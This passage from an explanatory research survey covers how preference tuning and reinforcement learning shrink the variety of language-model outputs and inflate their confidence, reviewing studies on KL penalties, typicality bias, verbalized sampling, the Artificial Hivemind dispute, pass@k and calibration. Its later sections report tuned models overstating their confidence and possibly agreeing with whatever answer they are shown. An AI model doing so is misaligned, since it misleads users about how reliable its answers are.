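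With this change, many runs of the test with 1 and 2 gave the two numbers about equally often. GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a small chat model on creative questions. They scored the results with a reward model that had played no part in training, and counted how many meaningfully different answers the chat model gave:

| Training | Reward | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 4.01 |
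| GRPO (a standard method) | 1.32 | 3.96 |
| RLOO (a standard method) | 1.28 | 3.88 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for reward and 0.25 for the number of different answers, so only the forward-KL version shows a clear gain in variety. In a drug-discovery test, the method found slightly more promising molecules than a standard algorithm, but they weren't more varied in overall structure.

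Giving all good answers equal probability helps a model explore solutions, but it doesn't copy people faithfully. If 2, 4 and 10 all passed the threshold, the model would give each a third of the time instead of 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time. The method also removes a safeguard, because the reference model's low probability for a bizarre answer no longer keeps that answer rare when the reward model overrates it.

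### Does reversing the penalty help?

Because forward KL has a reputation for covering all of the data, an obvious idea is to use it as the penalty instead. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum then has a different form:

π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Two answers with equal rewards again keep their old ratio, so this doesn't promote rare correct answers either. But when rewards differ, the lower-scoring answer fades more slowly. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and have rewards of 1 and 0.9:

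| β | Share of the worse answer, reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 27% | 29% |
| 0.01 | 0.005% | 4.8% |
| 0.001 | practically 0% | 0.5% |

Forward KL therefore leaves a little more variety, but at low β the model still gives one answer nearly all the time. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the strength of the penalty and the sizes of the rewards matter more than whether the penalty uses forward or reverse KL.

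In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report large gains from forward KL. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to write database queries and measured its success with one attempt and with 16, counting a problem as solved if any attempt was right. They tested it on Bird, which contains the kind of queries it trained on, and on Spider, a different collection. They also tested it on mathematics problems, which it hadn't trained on, with 8 to 64 attempts each.

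| Training | Bird, 1 attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 1 attempt | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| Forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% | 61.0% |

Forward and reverse KL did about equally well on Bird. Forward KL did better on the other tasks, where it prevented much of the damage training did to existing skills. But on both sets of queries, the untrained model solved the most problems when it had 16 attempts.

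Li and colleagues used a different method from the one GX-Chen and colleagues analysed. Before training, Li and colleagues had the model try each problem eight times. If it succeeded at least six times, they saved a correct answer and later trained the model to keep that answer likely, without using a reward. On the harder problems, they used the reward without a penalty. The forward-KL part is therefore imitation training on the model's earlier correct answers. The formula with Λ doesn't describe it, because that formula combines reward and penalty on the same problem.

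The direction of the penalty still seems to have mattered within this method. When Li and colleagues moved in steps from a penalty closer to reverse KL towards forward KL, success on Spider with 16 attempts rose from 80.1 to 85.7 percent. In another version, they applied both a related penalty and the reward to every problem. This raised success on Bird with 16 attempts to 76.6 percent, above the untrained model, but lowered success with one attempt to 57.4 percent, below the result of training with no penalty.

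Other work also suggests that this choice involves a trade-off. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a stronger reverse-KL penalty shrank reverse KL much faster than forward KL, as you would expect if the model had abandoned some of its earlier ways of solving problems. But *SAGE* (2026) reviews attempts to weaken or replace that penalty and warns that they often make training unstable or lower the success rate on a single attempt.

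### Raters who prefer familiar text

So far, the raters' preferences have been about the content of the answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters also prefer text that sounds familiar, because people tend to like what they have met before and find easy to process. They call this typicality bias and model it as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

Here r_true is how useful the answer really is, and the reference model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. (This α has nothing to do with the one in Soft Preference Learning.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

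π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β)

Any positive α sharpens the reference model's distribution. If a hundred jokes about coffee are equally funny, the last factor is the same for all of them, so tuning makes the most predictable joke more likely even if no rater prefers it for its content.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings, and measured how likely each answer was under two large base models. The more likely answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with an error of about 0.07.

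Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated an α of 0.57 using the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the total for the whole answer. The two agree only for one-token answers, where this α and a β of 0.1 would raise the reference model's probabilities to the power 6.7. For a 100-token answer, the equivalent α is 0.0057 and the power is 1.06, which is about as mild as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.95. Weakening the penalty to β = 0.01 raises that power to 1.57. The bias could therefore matter a lot under a weak penalty, but the estimate doesn't show that it is the main cause of repetitive long answers.

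The design also doesn't rule out that some of the preference for predictable text may be a preference for good text. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organization, and a base model may find the better-written one more likely. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text sampled to be improbable is often defective.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The base models assigned a higher probability to the preferred answer in about 52 to 62 percent of pairs. This time the researchers didn't match the answers for correctness, and one of the datasets had been rated by GPT-4 rather than people.

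A slight preference can have a large effect after tuning. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this pattern for length, where RLHF greatly amplifies raters' small tendency to choose longer answers. Skobelev and colleagues point out that collecting more ratings doesn't help, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would reproduce the raters' bias.

Removing the bias from the reward model could also make it less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an attempt to remove length bias that made the reward model worse at predicting raters' choices overall and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

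### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues change the prompt rather than the training. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. If tuning has made the model give the most likely response to any prompt, the most likely response to this prompt is a varied list. The method relies on the model's ability to describe a distribution, which GPT-4o could do for a 70/30 split even though it could not sample from it.

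When the researchers asked for a US state directly, the model named California 95 percent of the time. When they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for a list of states with probabilities, the probabilities were close to the states' relative frequencies in a large collection of training text. Their proof that such a list can reproduce the reference model's distribution assumes that the stated probabilities are accurate.

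They tested several models on creative writing and scored how different the outputs were from one another, with 100 as the maximum:

| Task | One answer at a time | A plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Asking for a list produced much of the gain, and nearly all of it for jokes. Human raters also found the outputs with probabilities the most varied on all three tasks. On questions with many valid answers, 100 responses covered 10 percent of those answers when the models gave one at a time, 64 percent when they gave plain lists and 67 percent when they gave lists with probabilities. Accuracy fell from 100 to 96 percent with either kind of list.

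The method can also bring a model closer to the spread of human behaviour. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, it made GPT-4.1's characters donate more like real people, about as closely as the characters of a smaller model trained on the human conversations.

Writing several answers takes more time and computation than writing one, and Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the basic version of verbalized sampling lowered quality, especially in smaller models. In a separate test, *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no advantage over simply asking for all the answers. With up to 100 answers per question, the plain request covered 92 percent of the valid answers for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 93 percent for GPT-4o, compared with 89 and 78 percent for the original verbalized sampling prompt.

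## How much variety is lost, and at which stage of training?

In November 2022, janus, who wrote the *Simulators* essay, described how OpenAI's text-davinci-002 often gave the same answers. Asked for a random number up to 100, for example, it favoured 97. janus first blamed RLHF, then learned that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on this model, only supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and highly rated outputs. In 2023, Kirk and colleagues compared the two stages in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* and found that RLHF reduced variety more than supervised fine-tuning did.

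Later comparisons of base and tuned models also suggest that tuning reduces variety. West and Potts, whose tuned models favoured the number 7, also had models play rock-paper-scissors and write poems. The tuned models became almost fully predictable in some game situations, and their poems were pleasant but less original. In *One Fish, Two Fish, but Not the Whole Sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used models to simulate groups of people and compared how much their concepts varied, such as which colours they associate with a word. No model matched the variety of real people, and preference-tuned models generally varied less than models with only instruction tuning.

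### One model, stage by stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3 through its training to find where the loss happens. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, from school mathematics to story writing, and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. A separate network turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Semantic diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of two answers to the same prompt, so it is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing.

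Three routes lead from the same base model. One produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, and another an instruction model, which answers directly. On the third route, the developers skipped SFT and DPO and applied reinforcement learning straight to the base model. The table gives each stage's effect as a share of the base model's diversity, averaged over the tasks:

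| Route | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruction model | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | none | none | −7% | 93% |

The first two routes use the same methods in the same order, but they lose variety at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues attribute this difference to the training data. In SFT, the reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million worked answers written by only two AI models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If those two write alike, a model that imitates them perfectly will have little variety, even though it had earlier learned to imitate millions of people.

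The instruction model started from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, which retained only 38 percent of the original diversity. Training it on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources raised that to 62 percent, and DPO then lowered it to 39 percent. DPO had little effect on the reasoning model's diversity, probably because so little was left to remove.

This is good evidence that the method alone doesn't determine how much variety is lost, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because the two routes also differ in their starting points and in whether the examples include reasoning. A cleaner test would train one copy of a model on answers from two teachers and another copy on answers from twenty, with everything else equal.

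Karouzos and colleagues ruled out one explanation for the lost variety, that writing out the reasoning forces the model towards one answer. When they made the reasoning model answer directly, its accuracy fell on all six tasks with checkable answers, but its variety didn't return.

The models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93 percent of their diversity, but they hardly improved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they got between 50 and 61 percent right on the first attempt, compared with 56 percent for the base model and 93 percent for the finished reasoning model. They may have kept their diversity because training changed them so little. The type of reward also mattered. Models rewarded for following instructions kept 99 percent of their diversity, while those rewarded for working code kept 88 percent.

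The loss varied by task. SFT and the later stages removed 78 percent of the reasoning model's diversity in conversations about contested values. In story writing, 16 samples from the base model amounted to about 6.9 clearly different stories, and 16 from either finished model amounted to about 2.6. An AI judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97 percent of the time. The wording of the reasoning model's stories became more varied, so counting distinct phrases would not have shown the loss.

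### Fewer mistakes or fewer ideas?

Some of the variety that tuning removes is just mistakes. Suppose a base model attempts a problem 16 times. Eight attempts are correct, using two different methods between them, and the other eight each contain a different mistake. If tuning removes the mistakes and keeps both methods, the answers become much more alike, but no useful variety is lost.

To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among the correct answers only. If diversity falls by 0.20 among all answers and by 0.12 among the correct ones, they count 60 percent of the loss as genuine narrowing and attribute the rest to the removal of errors. They got these results:

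| Task | Share of the loss that is genuine narrowing |
|---|---|
| Following formatting instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three tasks) | 57–64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | under 10% |

The figures for code may be too low, because embeddings can miss differences in how programs work. The reasoning model's correct programs were quite similar to one another in structure. In mathematics, variety did fall, but only by a small amount in absolute terms. The base model's correct answers to GSM8K problems amounted to about 1.7 different answers, compared with 1.3 to 1.6 for the finished models.

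Stories and questions about values have no correct answers to set apart, so this split isn't possible for them. Yet these are the tasks where people would most want to know whether tuning removed bad answers or minority views. There is also no direct count of viewpoints, because Karouzos and colleagues measured how far answers spread out, not whose opinions they express.

Majority voting shows that the models lost variety during tuning. On GSM8K, taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points, to about 80 percent, but added only 0.4 points to the reasoning model's 93 percent. Tuning had already made the most likely answer dominant, so voting could correct very little. On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, voting made every model less accurate because the most common answer was often the misconception.

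### The Artificial Hivemind dispute

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Artificial Hivemind* that different models share the same favourite answers, so asking several models would add little variety. They collected 26,000 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 50 times each. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

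When each of 25 leading models answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. In the best-known example, 25 models answered a request for a metaphor about time, and their answers appeared to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

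The paper won a best paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Co-author Yulia Tsvetkov warned that such groupthink could lead to shared blind spots and correlated errors (University of Washington Allen School, 2026). If so, a vote among models would help less, as happened with the questions about Colombian law.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues re-examined these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026), partly with the original answers. They had an AI model label what each answer compared time to. In the original answers from 43 models, 90 percent used the river, 4.5 percent a thief and 3.3 percent weaving. The answers had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. Newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI showed the same pattern, with the river in 80.5 percent of answers. Time was also an unusually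 favourable example for the claim that models give similar answers, since it was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

Their more important objection is to the baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, which have a typical similarity of about 0.11. But any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic, some vocabulary and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 percent exceeded 0.8.

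That doesn't explain everything, because 61 percent of pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests exceeded 0.8, two to three times the share among different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this remaining effect, and in their own tests, newer models averaged a similarity of 0.805 when answering the same request repeatedly. Models also wrote the different-idea pairs, so any style that all models share within a topic raises that baseline too.

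The two groups also disagreed about the remedy. Jiang and colleagues had tried a sampling method meant to increase variety, but it barely helped. The version of their paper that Schaeffer and colleagues quote concludes that the solution has to come from training. The current version calls training one part of a broader approach, and describes the comparison with unrelated requests as only a reference for scale.

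Schaeffer and colleagues tried changing the prompt instead, telling models to write as a poet known for startling imagery. This raised one measure of variety from 44 to 120. The measure is roughly the number of independent ways in which the pooled answers differ. The most common idea's share fell from 48 to about 35 percent of the answers that an AI model could classify, but the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were good. Prompting clearly makes the answers less alike, but it may not produce many more ideas.

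### How varied are people?

People have compared time to a river since antiquity, but without human answers to the same request, we can't tell whether 90 percent is a caricature of that habit or a fair copy. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from crowdworkers but dropped them because they suspected AI had written most of them.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, found a human comparison in OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. They chose 390 prompts in 13 languages, most with at least three human answers, and had 23 open-weight models answer each prompt 50 times. They used the same embedding network as the other two groups, so the results are roughly comparable, although the prompts differ:

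| Two answers compared | Typical similarity | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different people | 0.66 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different ideas from models | 0.70–0.72 | Schaeffer and colleagues |
| Same prompt, different models | 0.75 | Davey and colleagues |
| Same prompt, same model | 0.86 | Davey and colleagues |

Most of the similarity that stood out in the comparison with unrelated prompts also exists between people. But Davey and colleagues found that different models are still more alike than different people are in 12 of the 13 languages, all except Basque.

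The gap is largest when one model answers repeatedly. Davey and colleagues caution that this compares one model with several people, since nobody can ask a person the same question 50 times afresh. It is still the right comparison for studying imitation, because a perfect imitator's answers should vary about as much as different people's answers do, and these models' answers vary much less.

The human sample is small, with only about three answers per prompt. The models also wrote about four times as much as the people, but cutting every answer to 500 characters barely changed the gap on the two measures rechecked. Some small models looked more varied than people in Japanese or Basque only because they wrote gibberish. In general, the better a model translated into a language, the less varied its answers in that language were.

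The evidence still supports the Hivemind claim that models repeat themselves more than people repeat one another, and that models from different developers resemble each other somewhat more than people do. It does not support the two clusters or the argument that only retraining can help. It is still unknown how much more often models use a favourite idea than people do, because embeddings don't measure how often an idea appears.

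### One attempt or many?

Narrowing helps when a model gets one attempt, and can hurt when it gets many. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem half the time and a harder one 1 percent of the time. After tuning, it solves the first 95 percent of the time and the second 0.01 percent of the time. Averaged over the two problems:

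| Attempts | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| 5 | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| 256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The tuned model is nearly twice as good as the base model when each gets one attempt, but the base model is better when each gets five. Which comparison matters depends on whether the user has a way to recognize a correct answer. A program that checks proofs can find the one correct proof among 256 attempts, but someone asking a chatbot for advice usually sees a single answer and can't check it.

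Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models to versions of them trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models had overtaken them by 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do but reduces the range of problems it can solve.

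Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether the overtaking could be due to chance. In six of nine public models, the base model appeared to overtake the trained one, but only one case passed a statistical test, and only narrowly. None passed after a correction for the number of tests. Limits on answer length also distorted the results. When answers were limited to about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 31 percent of attempts and its trained version in 12 percent, and each unfinished attempt counted as a failure.

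Yang then gave four models four times as much room and 1,060 competition problems that had not appeared in the training data of the model behind the first row. The table shows each trained model's lead over its base model, in percentage points:

| Trained model | 1 attempt | 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 |
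| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 |

Only the two smaller models had statistically clear losses. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) uses an idealized model of training to argue that every gain in performance on a single attempt comes with a loss in performance over many attempts. If AceReason had such a loss, it didn't appear within 128 attempts.

The losses came from very few problems. For each of the two smaller models, the base model solved 33 problems (3 percent) at least once that the trained model never solved. Without these problems, the trained models would have stayed ahead. Training helped on most other hard problems. In one pair of problems, the base model solved each in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other.

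On the 33 problems, the trained models usually finished their answers properly but kept giving the same wrong answer to each, in just over half of their attempts. In about half of the cases, that answer was already the base model's most common mistake. Sharpening reinforces a common mistake but removes scattered ones, so it can lower accuracy on one problem and raise it on another that was equally hard.

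*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that the losses concentrate on problems the base model rarely solves. During training, a model typically makes only a few attempts at each problem, so a rare success may never appear and earn a reward. The paper proposes rewarding the model only on problems the base model solves often enough, and keeping it close to the base model on the rest.

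### Can reinforcement learning add anything new?

A model can learn to solve new problems and still score lower over many attempts, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that their base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During training, the model began to solve some of these but stopped solving a larger number of others. The base model may still have been able to solve some of the problems it failed, since it would miss a solution with a 0.1 percent chance per attempt in all 256 attempts 77 percent of the time.

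Chen and colleagues blame the losses on training for too long on problems the model can already solve. A model that solves a problem once in eight attempts is almost certain to solve it within 256, so more practice on that problem can't improve the success rate within 256 attempts, but it keeps narrowing the model's answers. Between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training problems, success with one attempt rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while success within 256 attempts fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. When the researchers trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, success within 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult tests.

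Sharpening can even extend what a model can do in practice. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that small errors compound over long chains of reasoning. If a model gets each of ten steps right half the time, it completes all ten in only 0.1 percent of attempts. Raising the success rate of each step to 90 percent increases that to 35 percent, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

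*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) may explain the conflicting results. In its controlled experiments, reinforcement learning made models more likely to solve a problem within 128 attempts only when pre-training had covered the task lightly and the training problems were just beyond what the model could reliably do. Yue and colleagues had tested mathematics and coding, which pre-training covers heavily.

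### Is one stage to blame?

Yang also compared reinforcement learning with SFT on 3,000 new problems, using versions of the same base model, a small Qwen model for mathematics. The four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model after about 200 attempts and had solved 10 to 17 fewer problems after 4,096, although the statistical evidence was clear for only one of them. The SFT version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and had solved 24 more problems by the end. But with one attempt, it led the base model by only about 12 percentage points, compared with 23 for one of the reinforcement-learning versions. In an earlier test, the base model gave an average of 18 different final answers per problem, the SFT version about 9 and the reinforcement-learning versions about 4.

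In Olmo 3, by contrast, SFT removed most of the variety and reinforcement learning alone removed little. The two studies measured variety differently. Yang counted final answers, including wrong ones, and Karouzos and colleagues compared meanings. The training also differed. Olmo's SFT used millions of answers from two AI models, while Yang's used reference solutions to 1,405 problems. Yang's reinforcement learning greatly improved the model's first attempts, but Olmo's, when applied directly to the base model, barely improved them on GSM8K. The loss of variety therefore seems to depend more on how similar the examples are and how much the rewards change the model than on whether the stage is SFT or reinforcement learning.

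## Why do tuned models become overconfident?

When tuning makes a model give the same answer almost every time, it raises the probability the model assigns to that answer. If the answer is no more likely to be right than before, that probability becomes misleading.

A model is calibrated if its probabilities agree with how often things turn out true. Of all the answers it gives with 70 percent confidence, 70 percent should be right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, counting larger groups more. For example, with 100 answers:

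| Confidence | Answers | Share that are right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 30 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 30 | 80% | 15 points |

The ECE is 0.4 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 9.5 points, or 0.095. This model is overconfident, because its confidence exceeds its accuracy in every group.

A low ECE doesn't make confidence useful. The model got 67 of the 100 answers right, so if it had given every answer 67 percent confidence, its ECE would be 0, but nobody could tell which answers to trust. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) describes two measures that help. AUROC is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome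 is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### True or widely believed?

A probability of 70 percent could be the chance that an answer is true, or the share of people who would give it. In the question about 2, 4 and 10, a model that answers 2 half the time matches the crowd, but that 50 percent is not the chance that 2 is right. A model that always answers 4 is right every time, but its answers don't show what the crowd thinks.

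The two targets agree only if the share of people who believe a statement matches its chance of being true, so that, for example, statements believed by 70 percent of people are true 70 percent of the time. This may be roughly true of some trivia, but not of popular myths. Matters of taste have no true answer, so only the second target applies to them.

Imitation training rewards a model only for predicting what the next writer will write. In a quiz's answer key, that is usually the truth, while on a forum it is whatever people there believe.

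### Why prediction rewards honest probabilities

The log penalty is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often each answer appears, so exaggerating them raises the penalty. If answer A appears in 70 percent of similar cases in the text and B in the rest, a model that gives A a probability of 70 percent has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives it 93 percent has an average penalty of 0.84.

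This explains calibration for single tokens, but a model can word the same answer in different ways, such as "Paris" or "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues therefore measured confidence in an answer's meaning in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025). They sampled 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those that meant the same thing. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence and checked whether that group's answer was right.

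Nakkiran and colleagues start with a miscalibrated model, such as one that is right only 60 percent of the time when its confidence is 70 percent. Making every wording of its top answer slightly less likely in those cases would lower its loss, from about 0.696 to 0.673 if there are only two possible answers. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment would lower its loss. They then assume that pre-training finds any adjustment that is easy to learn.

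This one is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. That is plausible for a question about the capital of France, but much less so for a long calculation, where the result depends on steps the model hasn't written yet.

In over 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they became underconfident. Their most common answer to school problems was almost always right, but that answer made up much less than 100 percent of the samples.

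The tuned models were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral-7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the one that also had DPO. The theory predicts this because DPO drops the log penalty that supervised fine-tuning keeps, but this is only one family, so the evidence is limited. The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues put five example answers before every question, which probably made the text look more like a quiz than a forum.

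### What sharpening does to confidence

If 70 percent of people prefer tea to coffee, a model that has learned this can be sharpened by cubing its probabilities. Cubing 0.70 and 0.30 gives 0.343 and 0.027, or about 93 and 7 percent after rescaling, so the model now answers "tea" 93 percent of the time and no longer matches the population. If the 70 percent was instead a calibrated estimate of the truth, the model still favours the same answers and is still right 70 percent of the time, but its confidence rises to 93 percent. Preference tuning typically sharpens far more than this, raising the raters' shares to a power between 10 and 100.

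Rewarding correct answers has a similar effect. Suppose a model can't solve a problem with certainty, but one answer has a 70 percent chance of being right and another has a 30 percent chance. If the model samples them in those proportions, it is right 58 percent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If it always gives the first answer, it is right 70 percent of the time. The reward therefore pushes the model's probability of giving the first answer towards 100 percent, although that answer's chance of being right is still 70 percent.

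OpenAI gave an early example in its 2023 report on GPT-4, which plotted accuracy against confidence on a multiple-choice test. The two matched closely before post-training and much less closely afterwards. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine later models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any.

Independent researchers can still test models whose base versions are public. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six on MMLU, using the probabilities of the four options as confidence. To separate the effect of tuning from that of the chat format, they ran each tuned model with and without the markers that divide a conversation into user and assistant messages. The table shows the ECE:

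| Model | Base | Tuned, plain text | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Tuning added an average of 13 points to the error, and the chat format added another 3. Tuning also raised the models' accuracy by about 4 points, so their confidence rose much more than their accuracy. This comparison can't show which stage of tuning was responsible.

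*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of reinforcement learning with checkable answers by training Qwen3-8B, already a tuned chat model, on mathematics problems. The model's average confidence on a competition test rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Over five tests, accuracy rose from 49 to 60 percent. Calibration also improved by the usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), which fell from 0.31 to 0.25.

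To show that overconfidence had still grown, the researchers used a measure that counts only groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. It rose from 0.31 to 0.36. Under their printed formula, it could never exceed the ECE, so they presumably averaged over the overconfident groups alone. If so, the remaining overconfidence became more severe even as the total gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. The model was badly calibrated before this training, so reinforcement learning caused only part of the problem.

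### Confidence in words

Most people who use a chatbot never see its token probabilities, but they can ask how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared several ways of asking. They showed the models each of the four options in turn and got a separate confidence for each one. These are the average ECEs for the six models:

| Source of the confidence | Base | Tuned, chat format |
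|---|---|---|
| Probability of replying that the option is true | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| A stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

The base models had fairly good token probabilities but stated very poor percentages, so they were already overconfident in words before tuning. The errors are large partly because three of every four options were wrong. A model that gave 86 percent confidence for every option would have an ECE of 0.61, the same as the tuned models' average. The tuned models may have been agreeing with whatever they were shown.

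Other tests give mixed results. *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a Llama 3 model's stated confidence was much better calibrated than its ordinary confidence (an ECE of 0.08 versus 0.28). On TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions, the two were almost equally bad, at 0.47 and 0.46. On a set of science questions, stated confidence was worse. In Ma and colleagues' tests, stated confidence was worse before and after reinforcement learning.

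A model's confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same option either in the user's message or in the assistant's reply, where it looked like the model's own. Confidence averaged 16 points higher in the assistant's reply when measured by token probability, 18 points higher by percentages and 27 points higher by phrases. The effect was small for the largest Llama model but reached 46 points for phrases in the larger Qwen model.

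The researchers therefore suggest correcting overconfidence without retraining, by showing a model its own answer as if the user had written it. In their tests, this lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. But most of the options were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in all of them would have helped. The gain might be smaller for answers the model chose itself, since more of those are right.

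Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also mention the idea that models sound sure because they copy how people express certainty. The base models' inflated percentages fit this idea. So does a result from *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), in which Wang, Luo and colleagues asked three tuned models to state their confidence in answers to mathematics problems. The models mostly gave a few high values, even for wrong answers, and gave values below 0.5 less than 5 percent of the time. People may also favour a few high values when they state their confidence.

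If models learn to copy people only in pre-training, copying can't fully explain their overconfidence, because tuning made their stated confidence worse. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite evidence that the reward models used in RLHF give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not the answers are right. None of these studies tested copying directly by asking people the same questions and comparing their stated confidence with the models'.

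### Why models guess

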